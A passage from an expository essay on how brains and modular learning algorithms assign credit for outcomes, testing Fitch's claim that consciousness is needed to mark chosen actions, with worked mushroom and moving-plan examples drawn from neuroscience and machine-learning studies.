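Eligibility traces alone don't show which action was taken. A trace marks activity, and sight was just as active as smell, so both could be blamed for the illness. A trace can distinguish the winning module from the losing ones only if winning changes the activity that the trace records. Traces also fade quickly. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on reinforcement in therapy for autism, cites an experiment on neurons in the striatum in which dopamine enlarged the spines that receive a neuron's inputs only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input.

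Copies of motor commands can bring about such a change. When one part of the brain commands a movement, it can send a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to other circuits. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* that the striatum can't learn properly without one. Some striatal neurons promote particular actions and others suppress them. The inputs to a promoting neuron strengthen if the neuron is active and dopamine then rises, while those to a suppressing neuron strengthen if it is active and dopamine then falls.

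On the usual account of the striatum, the neurons that promote eating and those that suppress leaving are both active when the forager chooses to eat. If the mushroom is bad, dopamine falls and the inputs to the active neurons that suppress leaving grow stronger, so the forager becomes more likely to eat the next mushroom. Unmarked punishment produced the same perverse result in the table. In simulations, a striatum that worked this way failed to learn a two-choice task when the only feedback was punishment for wrong choices.

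Lindsey and colleagues instead propose a model in which a copy of the selected action excites both the neurons that promote it and the neurons that suppress it. Suppose the promoters of eating are active at a level of 5 and the suppressors at 2. The difference, 3, determines how strongly the striatum favours eating. A copy that adds 4 to each leaves the difference at 3, so it doesn't disturb the choice. But the sum rises from 7 to 15, and in the simplest version of the model, learning is proportional to this sum times the change in dopamine. A fall in dopamine now mainly strengthens the suppressors of eating, as it should. A simulated striatum with these copies took about ten trials to learn which of two actions to take.

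The copy also reflects what the animal did when some other part of the brain made the choice. Lindsey and colleagues simulated a striatum that shared control with another pathway, in a task with ten situations and ten possible actions. Copies of the executed action were critical for learning, and copies of the action the striatum favoured were not an adequate substitute. This is very close to the problem in Fitch's third step, because the action the striatum favours may not be the one taken, and the striatum then needs information about the action that was. In the model, a connection from the motor system is enough to provide that information.

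Recordings from freely moving mice fit the model. Just before a movement, the neurons that promoted it were more active than usual and the neurons that suppressed it were less active. Once the movement began, activity rose in both. The same pattern appeared in four mice in which the researchers recorded both types of neuron at once. The recordings don't show where the copy comes from, and mice can't report what they are aware of. But the mechanism doesn't require the mouse to be able to report the movement or reason about it.

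A motor copy of this kind helps circuits close to the control of movement. The error may lie further back, for example in how the visual system classified the mushroom's cap. Attention-gated reinforcement learning, which the neuroscientists Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen proposed in 2005, addresses this case. Rombouts, Bohte and Roelfsema (2015), in *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories*, extended the idea to tasks that require memory. Their network has a layer of sensory units, a layer of association units and a layer with one unit for each action. It learns as follows:

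1. Activity passes forward, and each action unit predicts how much reward its action will bring.
2. The action units compete, and the one with the highest prediction usually wins. The winner's activity becomes 1 and that of all the others becomes 0.
3. The winner sends feedback to the association units, most strongly to those that contributed most to its victory. This feedback leaves fading tags, a form of eligibility trace, on the connections responsible for the choice.
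4. After the outcome, a chemical signal such as dopamine carries the reward prediction error δ to every connection.
5. Each connection changes by β × δ × its tag, where β is the learning rate.

The tag on a connection from an association unit to the winning action grows by the association unit's activity. Connections to losing actions gain no tag. The tag on a connection from a sensory unit to an association unit grows by the product of the sensory unit's activity, the association unit's sensitivity to its input, and the strength of the feedback from the winning action.

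Suppose the association layer has a smell unit with an activity of 0.8 and a sight unit with an activity of 0.9. Eating wins, δ is −10, β is 0.1 and the tags haven't yet faded. The connection from smell to "eat" changes by 0.1 × −10 × 0.8 = −0.8. The connection from sight to "leave it" doesn't change, but the connection from sight to "eat" changes by −0.9 because the sight unit was active when eating won. The update therefore depends on the connection, not just on the module it comes from, and it makes the network less likely to eat a mushroom that looks like this one.

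Blame also reaches earlier connections. Suppose a sensory unit with an activity of 1 feeds the smell unit, whose sensitivity is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16. If the feedback strength is 0.5, the tag is 1 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 and the connection changes by −0.08.

Rombouts and colleagues show mathematically that these changes follow the gradient of the squared prediction error, the direction that reduces it fastest. They have no proof that the network always finds the best solution, but in their simulations it reliably learned difficult memory tasks. Each connection uses only information available at that connection. *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain* (2018) extended the approach to networks with more layers and tested it on standard image sets. *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning for self-adaptive brain-machine interface* (2025)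 discusses the same rule for brain-machine interfaces. Engineers can use it there without assuming that the network is conscious.

Fitch's argument requires the report of the action to reach every module. In attention-gated learning, only the error does, and it doesn't indicate which action the network took. That information travels back from the winning action along the connections that led to it. Fitch's fourth step therefore combines two requirements that can be separated, marking the action and sending the mark to every module. Efficient learning in a large network needs some way to mark the action, but the mark doesn't have to go everywhere.

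There is some evidence that brains use such feedback. *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks* cites experiments in which monkeys had to trace a curve by eye and respond to it. Neurons in the visual cortex responded more strongly to the curve the monkey selected than to the other one, even when the selection was wrong. A record for assigning blame must likewise mark what the animal did rather than what it should have done. In people, *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations* reports that attention increased the effect of reward on learning in a visual search task, as the theory predicts.

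Attention can operate without awareness, so the word "attention" in the theory's name doesn't imply awareness. In the 2015 network, the feedback affects only which connections can learn. It doesn't alter the activity of the association units, so it adds no content that a workspace could broadcast.

A defender of Fitch could reply that this works only where feedback connections already run from the action back to whatever contributed to it. Suppose the forager ate the mushroom because she half remembered a conversation, inferred that her aunt had meant this species and trusted her aunt. The processes involved may never have worked together before, and the brain may have no existing feedback connections from the action to each of them. A global report of the action would reach them all. Such a report could plausibly matter in cases like this, but they cover far less than learning in parallel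 brains generally.

### Recordings of credit assignment

If the brain marks its choices, traces of the chosen option should be present when the outcome arrives. Brown University's *Study illustrates how the cortex assigns credit for causality* (2017) describes a test of this by the neurosurgeon Wael Asaad and colleagues. Two macaques saw four images in a grid and chose one. The correct image earned them a sip of juice and a green circle, and any other choice produced a red X. The correct image changed many times over thousands of trials, so the monkeys had to keep working out which one it was. In a control task, the correct answer was a corner of the grid, whatever image appeared there.

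The images had disappeared by the time the feedback came. *Prefrontal neurons solve the temporal credit assignment problem during reinforcement learning* (Asaad and Eskandar, 2010), an early report on the task, explains that the green circle was also the same whichever image was correct. To learn which image was correct, the monkey's brain itself had to supply the identity of the chosen image.

The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the top of the forehead, and used software to identify images and outcomes from the neurons' activity. When the feedback arrived, many neurons still represented the chosen image and also responded to the feedback. They represented the image more faithfully early on, while the monkeys were working out the answer, than later, when the monkeys were choosing the same image by habit. In the control task, some neurons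 responded when the images appeared, but the activity didn't represent the image again at the time of the reward. This suggests that the activity during feedback in the main task isn't just left over from seeing the image.

It is less clear how closely the activity at feedback matches the original response. The 2017 analysis found that the neurons used the same code at both times. But in the 2010 report, among neurons that distinguished the images at both times, the order of preference for the four images was the same in only 11 per cent of cases. Four images can be ranked in 24 ways, so chance would produce about 4 per cent. Individual neurons' preferences at the two times were therefore related but usually not the same.

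Calangiu, Kollmorgen and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective and retrospective representations of saccadic movements in primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from this part of the brain in three monkeys as they made rapid eye movements called saccades. The strongest signal represented the saccade the monkey had just made, which is even closer to a report of what the body did. In one monkey, software could identify which of 11 directions the eyes had moved in far more often than the 9 per cent expected by chance, and its accuracy was still high up to two seconds after the movement began. Planning activity was limited to saccades that could directly earn a reward, but the memory signal followed every kind of saccade examined, including those the monkeys made freely between trials.

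This signal is a good candidate for the record that Fitch describes, but it is doubtful evidence that the record is conscious. People make several saccades a second and notice very few of them, so if the human brain keeps a similar record, most of it probably never reaches awareness. The signal's role in learning is also uncertain, because it hardly changed as the monkeys' performance improved over days and months. In rodents, *Active maintenance of eligibility trace in rodent prefrontal cortex* found that prefrontal neurons keep a record of the chosen action for about a second until the outcome arrives, but it also leaves open whether the record helps to assign credit.

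Human studies can use longer delays and more complicated instructions. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues, 2025), 20 volunteers chose between two abstract shapes while a scanner measured their brain activity. Each shape led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. The screen showed each card's point value on that trial, so the volunteers had to keep track of which shape currently led to which card.

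In the direct condition, the gift card appeared four to eight seconds after the choice. In the indirect condition, the volunteers made another choice before they saw the outcome of the earlier one. Their later choices showed that they mostly credited the right shape in both conditions, though less precisely in the indirect one.

Witkowski and colleagues trained software to identify the chosen shape from brain activity when the outcome appeared. In the direct condition, the software succeeded with activity from the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the right hippocampus, which is important for memory. Results from the opposite sides fell just short of statistical significance. In the indirect condition, neither region gave reliable results overall, but the right frontal pole carried information about the choice whose outcome was still to come. The more clearly the frontal pole represented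 that choice, the more clearly the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented it when its outcome appeared.

The researchers interpret this as the person holding a choice in a "pending" state while dealing with something else. Monkey brains may do this differently. *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex* reports that the frontal pole carried little information about the object a monkey had chosen, while a region further back carried much more.

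The study doesn't show whether awareness matters, because the volunteers had been told how the task worked. The screen displayed "Your latest choice" in one condition and "Your previous choice" in the other. In their published reply to reviewers, Witkowski and colleagues explain that they removed the ambiguity to be sure which choice deserved the credit. They add that isolating the role of this knowledge would require a condition without instructions. The volunteers never said whether they were thinking of the earlier shape when the outcome appeared. The activity might have accompanied a conscious memory of the shape, or it might have linked the shape to the gift card without one.

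An experiment on learning with several possible cues suggests that people can assign credit based on a guess they don't deliberately form. In *Neural Mechanisms of Credit Assignment in a Multicue Environment*, Akaishi, Kolling and colleagues estimated from trial to trial which cue each person was treating as relevant. That cue got the credit if the outcome confirmed the prediction; otherwise, the person's focus moved to another cue, which got the credit instead. The researchers describe this guessing as implicit, but to show that it was unconscious, they would also need evidence that people couldn't say which cue they were relying on.

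### Would anything that marks its choices be conscious?

Fitch anticipates an objection. If consciousness is what marks the chosen action, a chess program seems to be conscious, because it considers many moves, plays one and can easily record which one it played.

For lack of space, Fitch answers only briefly that subjective feeling also depends on particular features of living cells, and he refers readers to his earlier paper, *Nano-intentionality* (2008). There he points to the ability of eukaryotic cells, the kind that make up animals, plants and fungi, to rearrange their own structure in response to damage, nutrients and their individual history. He argues that no existing computer or computer component can do this.

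This answer excludes the chess program, but it weakens the original argument. If a program can mark its choices and learn from them without feeling anything, then doing so doesn't require feeling. The need to assign credit would explain why brains keep a record of their actions, but the properties of cells would have to explain why having that record feels like anything.

The answer also doesn't help with records inside the brain. Striatal neurons are living eukaryotic cells, and evidence from mice suggests they receive a copy of the action the animal performed. If such copies can be unconscious, then living cells and a record of the action are not enough for experience. Fitch could add that the record must reach the whole brain, which would exclude a copy confined to the striatum. But attention-gated learning works without the brain-wide reach that he proposes.

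## Working out each module's share of credit

Even with a record of what the body did, the modules need a rule for dividing credit for the outcome. Taking the same amount from every module that proposed eating the mushroom penalized the habit module too much, because it had little influence on the choice. Three algorithms divide credit more precisely. They differ in what information each module needs, what they calculate and where. If the modules can do all the calculation themselves, credit assignment doesn't need a central distributor, conscious or otherwise.

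### Experts that can stay silent

In the Conscious Turing Machine, modules compete in a tournament to broadcast a message. Each module runs its own learning rule, which Blum and Blum call a sleeping experts algorithm. An expert here is anything that makes predictions, and it is "asleep" when it makes no prediction about the current question.

Every module keeps a list of the messages it has submitted, including those that never reached the stage. Later it may find out whether a particular message was right. In the simplest version of the rule, it then does one of three things:

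- If the message that reached the stage was right, the module does nothing.
- If the message on the stage was wrong and the module's own message was right, the module multiplies the weights it gives its messages by 3/2.
- If both messages were wrong, the module corrects its error as far as it can and multiplies its weights by 1/2.

After an adjustment, the module marks the message as handled so that it doesn't count it twice. Blum and Blum also allow a milder version, in which a module that was wrong can reduce or skip its demotion if a different message reached the stage.

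Their example is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". One module handles the rule, and another handles only the word "caffeine", which breaks the rule. If the rule module starts with a weight of 8 and the caffeine module with a weight of 1, the first misspelling changes the weights to 4 and 1.5, and the second changes them to 2 and 2.25. In a deterministic version of the machine, the larger weight always wins, so the mistakes and the adjustments stop there. In the probabilistic version, the caffeine module now wins 53 per cent of the time, and each further mistake raises that chance. Its growing weight does no harm elsewhere because the module is inactive for every other word, but the rule module has lost three quarters of its weight because of one exception.

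The forager now finds a species of mushroom she has never picked before, so habit is asleep and makes no proposal. Smell has a weight of 6 and proposes eating it, while sight has a weight of 3 and proposes leaving it. Smell wins, and the forager eats the mushroom and falls ill. Smell's weight falls to 3, sight's rises to 4.5 and habit's stays at 1, so sight's chance of winning against smell rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

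If habit had been awake and had also proposed eating, its weight would have fallen from 1 to 0.5, and smell's weight would have fallen by 3. These losses are proportional to each module's influence, and neither weight could ever reach zero. This is fairer than taking the same amount from each.

Blum and Blum chose to multiply a module's weight by 3/2 for a promotion and by 1/2 for a demotion so that equal numbers of each leave the average weight unchanged. This holds across modules of equal weight, since if two modules have weight 4 and one is promoted while the other is demoted, their weights become 6 and 2. But a promotion and a demotion of the same module multiply its weight by 3/4, so a module that is right half the time when the stage is wrong will gradually lose weight.

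### The regret guarantee

Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, set out a general mathematical version in 1997. One of their examples is sorting news articles by topic, with an expert for each word that is awake only when the word appears. In each round, the learner combines the predictions of the awake experts into one. The outcome then reveals a loss for the learner and for every awake expert, and the learner updates the weights:

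1. It leaves the weights of sleeping experts unchanged.
2. It multiplies each awake expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate.
3. It rescales the awake experts' weights so that their total is the same as before.

In the mushroom example, suppose proposing "eat" has a loss of 1 and proposing "leave it" has a loss of 0. If η is ln 3, or about 1.1, a loss of 1 divides a weight by 3. Smell's weight falls from 6 to 2, and sight's stays at 3. The total drops from 9 to 5, so the learner multiplies both weights by 9/5 to restore it, which gives 3.6 for smell and 5.4 for sight.

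| | Before the meal | After the simple rule | After multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell's weight | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Sight's weight | 3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Habit's weight (asleep) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sight's chance while habit sleeps | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Habit's chance once it wakes | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Both rules change the balance between smell and sight by the same amount, but the rescaling matters for habit. Without it, the simple rule lowers the total weight from 10 to 8.5, so habit gains influence even though it proposed nothing.

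The formal version comes with a guarantee about regret. RHUL's *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, gives the guarantee for experts that are always awake. For suitable measures of loss, and for any expert:

learner's total loss ≤ expert's total loss + (ln N)/η

Here N is the number of experts. The difference between the two totals is a cumulative form of counterfactual regret, meaning how much better the learner would have done by always following that expert. The guarantee extends to experts that sleep if we treat a sleeping expert as making the same prediction as the learner. Their losses in those rounds are then equal and cancel out, so the guarantee covers the rounds in which the expert was awake.

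Freund and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chooses. One of their measures of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the actual outcome. With this measure, η is 1 and the extra loss is at most ln N, which is about 16 for ten million experts. Adding modules therefore raises this bound only slightly.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the simple rule in the Conscious Turing Machine. The learner in the theorem averages the awake experts' predictions, updates after every round and rescales the weights, whereas the machine broadcasts one message and its modules adjust their weights only when that message was wrong. Blum and Blum state that sleeping experts algorithms eventually make modules neither too assertive nor too timid, but they give no separate proof for the simple rule.

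They also point out that computer scientists usually treat these algorithms as central procedures that adjust all the weights. In their machine, each module adjusts its own. This is easy because a module needs only its own loss to shrink its weight. Only the rescaling needs information about other modules, and that information is a single number, the total weight before shrinking divided by the total after (here 9/5).

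The machine therefore has no central component, including its stage, that works out which modules were wrong or penalizes them. The broadcast does carry one signal that affects every module at once, the overall mood. When the mood is negative, modules lower the weights of their current messages by a fixed fraction, and when it is positive they raise them. This signal doesn't assign credit, because modules respond to it in the same way whether they were right or wrong.

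### Learning about a proposal that lost

To apply the simple rule, a module needs information about whether its own message and the message on the stage were right. The broadcast supplies the message on the stage. Evidence about whether each message was right can come from a later broadcast, direct links with other modules or the senses.

In one of Blum and Blum's examples, someone at a party can't remember an acquaintance's name. One module suggests that it begins with S, and another that it begins with T. An hour later, a third module produces "Tina" with great certainty, and the name reaches the stage and is broadcast. The module that suggested S can then correct itself, even if it has no link to the module that produced the name. The advantage of broadcasting here is convenience, since a link between the two modules would have done the same job.

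The acquaintance's name is Tina whatever anyone guesses, but when modules propose actions, what the forager finds out depends on which action she takes. If she eats the mushroom and falls ill, she can infer that leaving it, as sight proposed, would have been better, because leaving it does no harm. But if she leaves it, she can't tell whether eating it, as smell proposed, would have been a mistake. And if another module had proposed cooking it first, the illness from eating it raw would not show whether cooking would have helped. The theorem of Freund and colleagues doesn't cover these last two cases, because it assumes that the outcome reveals how every awake expert would have done.

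One standard remedy is to learn from a proposal only when it wins, and to divide the outcome by the proposal's chance of winning. Suppose smell's message wins six times in ten and a reward of −10 follows each win. Smell records −10/0.6 ≈ −16.7 when it wins and 0 when it loses, so its average is the correct −10. The Conscious Turing Machine's broadcast contains the numbers this requires. When smell wins, its message carries its own weight, 6, and the summed intensity of all the messages, 10, so every module can work out that the chance was 6/10. The simple rule doesn't use this information. The method is also very noisy for modules that rarely win. A module that wins one time in a thousand would record −10,000 for that win and 0 the other 999 times.

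Otherwise, a module needs another source of evidence about its losing proposals, such as seeing someone else eat the mushroom and stay well. It then needs a record of what it proposed. Blum and Blum give each module enough memory to hold a message for every clock tick of the machine's life, about ten billion in all, whereas an eligibility trace fades within seconds.

### Subtracting everyone else's share

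The sleeping experts rule suits modules that produce competing answers to the same question. Modules can also pursue different goals at the same time, as when someone running for a bus has to dodge other pedestrians. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010) study this case in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*. Each of their modules tracks only the part of the situation that matters to its goal and learns how valuable each action is for that goal. The system adds up the modules' values for each action and picks an action at random, favoring those with higher totals.

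The difficulty is that the reward also arrives as a total. If the runner gets a reward of 6, no signal shows how much of it came from getting closer to the bus and how much from avoiding a collision. Each active module estimates its own share with this rule:

new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × (total reward − sum of the other active modules' estimates)

The learning rate β lies between 0 and 1. The expression in the last brackets is the reward minus the parts attributed to the other modules.

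Suppose a forager is gathering berries while trying to stay dry. The berry module's estimated contribution is 3 and the staying-dry module's is −1, but the total reward is 6. With β at 0.1, the berry module's new estimate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (6 + 1) = 3.4, and the staying-dry module's is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (6 − 3) = −0.6. Both estimates rise by 0.4, which is a tenth of the gap between the estimated total of 2 and the actual total of 6.

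A single outcome therefore doesn't show which module was mistaken. The algorithm works out each module's share by using outcomes from different combinations of modules. If modules A and B together earn 6, A and C earn 4, and B and C earn 2, then A must earn 4, B must earn 2 and C must earn 0. If A and B were always active together, their shares could never be separated. Rothkopf and Ballard therefore require varied combinations, and they conclude that pursuing several goals at once, which researchers usually regard as a complication, helps this kind of learning.

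With a fixed β, a module that has already learned its share can unlearn it when it works alongside modules whose estimates are still poor. Rothkopf and Ballard's improved version gives each module its own β, equal to the variance of that module's estimate divided by the sum of all the active modules' variances and the noise variance. If an uncertain module has a variance of 4, a more certain one has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 5, the modules' learning rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so the uncertain module is corrected for four times as much of the error.

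Once a module has estimated its share, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to update the value of the action the body took. That action may differ from the one the module valued most, because the other modules also influence the choice. Rothkopf and Ballard's algorithm therefore also relies on the record of the executed action that Fitch thought consciousness provided, but the modules are simply given this record.

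Rothkopf and Ballard tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent on a grid of 25 squares collected three kinds of food while a predator chased it. It earned 1 for each item of food and 0.5 for each step on which it avoided the predator, but its modules received only the total. Each module had to track 625 combinations of positions, whereas a single learner tracking the agent, the food and the predator together would have faced almost ten million. The food and predator in each episode were drawn from 15 kinds of food and 5 predators. The modules' estimates approached the true rewards when β was between 0.01 and 0.2, but when β was 0.5 they did not do so before the simulation ended. The version based on uncertainty learned fastest.

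The second simulation placed a human-like figure on a virtual pavement, where it had to stay on the path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. The true rewards were 0.8 for staying on the path, 1 for avoiding an obstacle and 4 for each piece of litter. In each episode, two or three of these tasks were active for 325 steps of 0.3 seconds. The modules started with random estimates of their separate rewards and received only the total rewards, but their estimates became good over the course of 1,000 episodes. An earlier version of the same task had needed a separate reward signal for each module.

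Each module needs an accurate share of the credit because small errors accumulate. If a module overestimates its reward by 0.5 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it overestimates the long-run value by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Rothkopf and Ballard warn that such a bias can disrupt behaviour when the module is later used in a new combination with other modules.

They do not appeal to consciousness. A workspace theorist might recognize two features of the system: it allows at most four active modules, a limit based on research into human multitasking, and every active module has access to a shared sum. But the sum, like a pulse of dopamine, has no content that anyone could report or reason from. Some mechanism must add up the estimates and share the result, but it doesn't have to judge which module did well.

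The method's main limitation is that the total reward must be a sum of separate contributions, so rival predictions of a single outcome need a different rule. The forager's illness doesn't consist of one part from smell and another from sight. Say smell, sight and habit predict that eating the mushroom will be worth +2, −8 and +1, and it turns out to be worth −10. The predictions add up to −5, so the rule would lower all three equally, to about 0.3, −9.7 and −0.7, to make them add up to −10. Smell would still predict a slightly positive value, and sight's prediction would have changed as much as the others, although it had been nearly right.

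### Giving responsibility to the best predictor

Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, propose such a rule as part of a model of the whole cortex. They place the model's central component, which they call the cognitive reality monitoring network, in the prefrontal cortex.

Each module is a pair of models that work in opposite directions. In vision, the inverse model goes from an image to a description of what is there, such as a mushroom with a white cap. The generative model goes from the description back to the image such a mushroom should produce. In movement, the inverse model turns a desired hand position into a command, and the generative model uses a copy of the command to predict where the hand will go. If the pair suits the situation and both models are accurate, their results agree. A pair that specialises in moving the foot will show a large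 mismatch when the task is to move the eyes.

Each module also has its own reward prediction error, which it computes together with the basal ganglia. The module's overall error, e, combines the two:

e² = (mismatch)² + w × (reward prediction error)²

The number w sets how much the reward matters. The prefrontal network then turns these errors into responsibility signals, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how far each module controls behaviour and how much it learns. With a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, function of width σ, the responsibility of module i is:

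λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/2σ²) ÷ the sum of exp(−eⱼ²/2σ²) over all modules j

Kawato and Cortese write σ² where this formula has 2σ², which only changes the scale on which they measure the width.

In the mushroom example, the mismatches are zero, w is 1 and the width is 6. The last column shows each module's reward prediction error multiplied by its responsibility and a learning rate of 0.1, which is a simple way to make responsibility control learning.

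| Module | Predicted value | Reward prediction error | exp(−e²/72) | Responsibility | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | +2 | −12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Sight | −8 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Habit | +1 | −11 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.16 |

Sight made the best prediction, so it gets most of the responsibility and learns at the highest rate. Its error was small, though, so its prediction doesn't change the most in this example. With a narrower width of 3, its responsibility would be above 0.99, and it would do almost all the learning.

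"Responsibility" in this sense is therefore very different from blame. The smell module's prediction favored eating and had the most influence, but it only falls from +2 to about +1.9. This makes sense if modules are specialists, because smell may be excellent for judging fruit, and a large correction after one bad mushroom could spoil that. It is better to shift responsibility for mushrooms to the sight module and refine its predictions about them. The drawback is that if the forager finds the same kind of mushroom in the dark, the smell module's prediction will still favor eating it.

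To hand over control, the network must also assign responsibility before the outcome occurs. Kawato and Cortese therefore add a prior, which estimates each module's responsibility from abstract descriptions of the situation. The network trains this prior on the responsibilities it calculates once the errors are available. After enough bad meals, just seeing a white cap could give control to the sight module.

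### Entropy and consciousness

Kawato and Cortese then connect responsibility to consciousness through entropy, which measures how evenly the responsibilities are spread:

S = −(the sum of λᵢ × ln λᵢ over all modules)

When one module has far more responsibility than the others, entropy is low and the person becomes conscious of what that module represents. Entropy is high when responsibility is spread evenly, and the person is then conscious of nothing the modules represent. In the mushroom example, entropy is about 0.74, on a scale from 0, where one module has all the responsibility, to ln 3 (about 1.10), where the three modules share it equally.

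Entropy measures how concentrated responsibility is, not how accurate the modules are. If all three modules had correctly predicted −10, each would have a responsibility of 1/3 and entropy would be at its maximum, so the formula would make the forager least conscious when every module was right. If the modules had instead predicted +20, +18 and +30, all far from −10, the one predicting +18 would still get 83 per cent of the responsibility, and entropy would fall to 0.45. The prior might correct some of these cases, but entropy alone doesn't show whether the module with the most responsibility is accurate or just less wrong than the others.

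The result also depends heavily on the width. With the original predictions, entropy is about 0.01 at a width of 3 and almost 1.10 at a width of 20. Measuring entropy in a brain would therefore mean little without an independent way to determine the width.

The model also has difficulty explaining why people often become most aware of their situation when something surprises them, which is also when they have the most to learn. Large errors can leave no module with a clear advantage, in which case the model predicts high entropy and no consciousness. Cortese and Kawato (2024), in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, reply that the brain may quickly devote resources to the relevant modules, which reduces the error and produces a conscious percept. If so, consciousness arises after the brain has begun to work out which module to trust.

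The equations also support this. The network calculates responsibilities from errors, then uses the responsibilities to control learning and, separately, to calculate entropy. None of Kawato and Cortese's equations uses entropy to change a module, although they say that minimising entropy helps to drive learning. If we deleted the entropy calculation from the mushroom example, every number in the table would stay the same.

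Cortese and Kawato write that the network could be a model of phenomenal consciousness but not of access consciousness or attention. The network doesn't need to broadcast to all modules. They argue that it is enough for the prefrontal cortex to select a module and communicate with it in both directions. They expect most reinforcement learning to be unconscious, with consciousness necessary only for vast problems that involve many senses and many levels of abstraction.

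Most of the evidence for the model is indirect. Some comes from neurofeedback experiments in which people learned from patterns in their own brain activity without knowing what the patterns were. The experiments suggest that monitoring one's own confidence is connected with learning, but they don't measure responsibility signals. Cortese and Kawato write that these signals are hard to measure because researchers usually can't observe the paired models directly, don't know where one module ends and another begins, and lack a description of how the brain forms abstractions. An easier prediction to test is that people should be able to judge their confidence in several features of an object as quickly and accurately as in one, since the model allows several modules to have their own confidence signals at once.

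### Which algorithm has a central distributor?

| | Sleeping experts in the Conscious Turing Machine | Rothkopf and Ballard's method | Cognitive reality monitoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a module needs to know | Whether its own message and the broadcast message were right | The action taken, the total reward and the sum of the other active modules' estimates | Its own errors and its responsibility |
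| What the algorithm calculates | New weights for the module's messages | The module's share of the reward | How well the module predicted compared with the others |
| Where | In each module | In each module, apart from the shared sum | Errors in or near each module, responsibilities in the prefrontal cortex |

Only the cognitive reality monitoring network has a central distributor. Its prefrontal component collects errors from all the modules, compares them and sends responsibilities back. Kawato and Cortese describe the design as "half centralized" because the errors arise locally.

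Even this centre may be unnecessary. To calculate its responsibility, a module needs only its own error and the sum at the bottom of the formula, which is about 1.27 in the mushroom example. The smell module could divide its 0.135 by 1.27 and get 0.11 without any other part of the brain comparing it with sight. A circuit would only have to add up the modules' signals and send back the total, much as modules share a sum in Rothkopf and Ballard's method. The prefrontal cortex might still do the comparison for other purposes, such as learning the prior, which depends on information from many modules.

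None of the three algorithms combines a central distributor with conscious access. In the machine where conscious awareness is defined as a broadcast, the modules divide the credit themselves. The network with the distributor doesn't need a global broadcast, and the paper describing it links it to experience rather than access. Rothkopf and Ballard's modules learn their shares without a central distributor or conscious access.

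Conscious access could still help establish what the outcome is evidence of, which all three algorithms take for granted. Suppose a friend phones the forager the next day and says that everyone who drank milk from a certain farm fell ill. The forager remembers having some at breakfast and concludes that the mushroom was probably harmless. To reach this conclusion, she has to understand what her friend says, connect it with a memory and reason about both, which are typical uses of consciously accessed information. Smell, sight and habit could then adjust their own weights without further help, provided that they can revise earlier updates. The simple sleeping experts rule doesn't allow this, because smell and sight marked their messages as settled when the forager fell ill.

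## Finding the failed step after a delayed outcome

In the mushroom example, one choice led to one outcome. Most plans have several steps, and the outcome comes only after the last one. Suppose a woman who is moving house makes this plan: Anna will leave the key to the yard under a flowerpot, Ben will probably use it to open the gate, and Carla can then drive the van in. That evening she learns that the van never got in. At least one step failed, but the outcome doesn't show which.

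A longer delay makes the failed step harder to find. *No learning where to go without first knowing where you're coming from* describes experiments in which people found a target location by moving around, but did worse when the signal of success came late. The paper's explanation is that the number of movements that could have caused the signal grows with each moment, and most of them had nothing to do with it.

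Temporal-difference learning passes value back along a sequence, one step per trial. Eligibility traces let a single outcome update the values of all the steps at once, with smaller updates for earlier steps. The table applies both to the moving plan, with a failure worth −10, starting values of 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting.

| Change in value | Anna leaves the key | Ben opens the gate | Carla drives in |
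|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning, one failure | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Temporal-difference learning, three failures | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| Traces that fade by a fifth per step, one failure | −3.2 | −4 | −5 |

Both methods lower the value of Carla's step the most because it came last. If Anna, Ben and Carla took part in many plans in different combinations, the averages would eventually show which of them is unreliable, much as varied combinations of modules do in Rothkopf and Ballard's method. A plan that someone uses only once provides no such averages.

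### Thinking about a failed plan

Edmund Rolls, who ties only explicit reasoning about a plan to consciousness, built his higher-order syntactic thought theory around this problem (*Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, 2020). A first-order thought is about the world, such as "Ben will open the gate". A higher-order thought is about another thought, such as "I was assuming that Ben would open the gate". Syntax is whatever keeps track of the roles that symbols play, distinguishing "Anna gives Ben the key" from "Ben gives Anna the key". It doesn't have to involve words, since an inner symbolic code would do.

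Rolls's own example has the same form as the moving plan. If A does X, B will probably do Y, and then C will be able to do Z. The theory describes four stages:

1. A first-order system builds the plan from symbols that refer to real people, things and events.
2. The plan fails, because C could not do Z.
3. A second-order system goes back over the steps. Using knowledge of the situation and of how likely each step was, it guesses that B did not do Y.
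4. It changes the plan so that success no longer depends on B.

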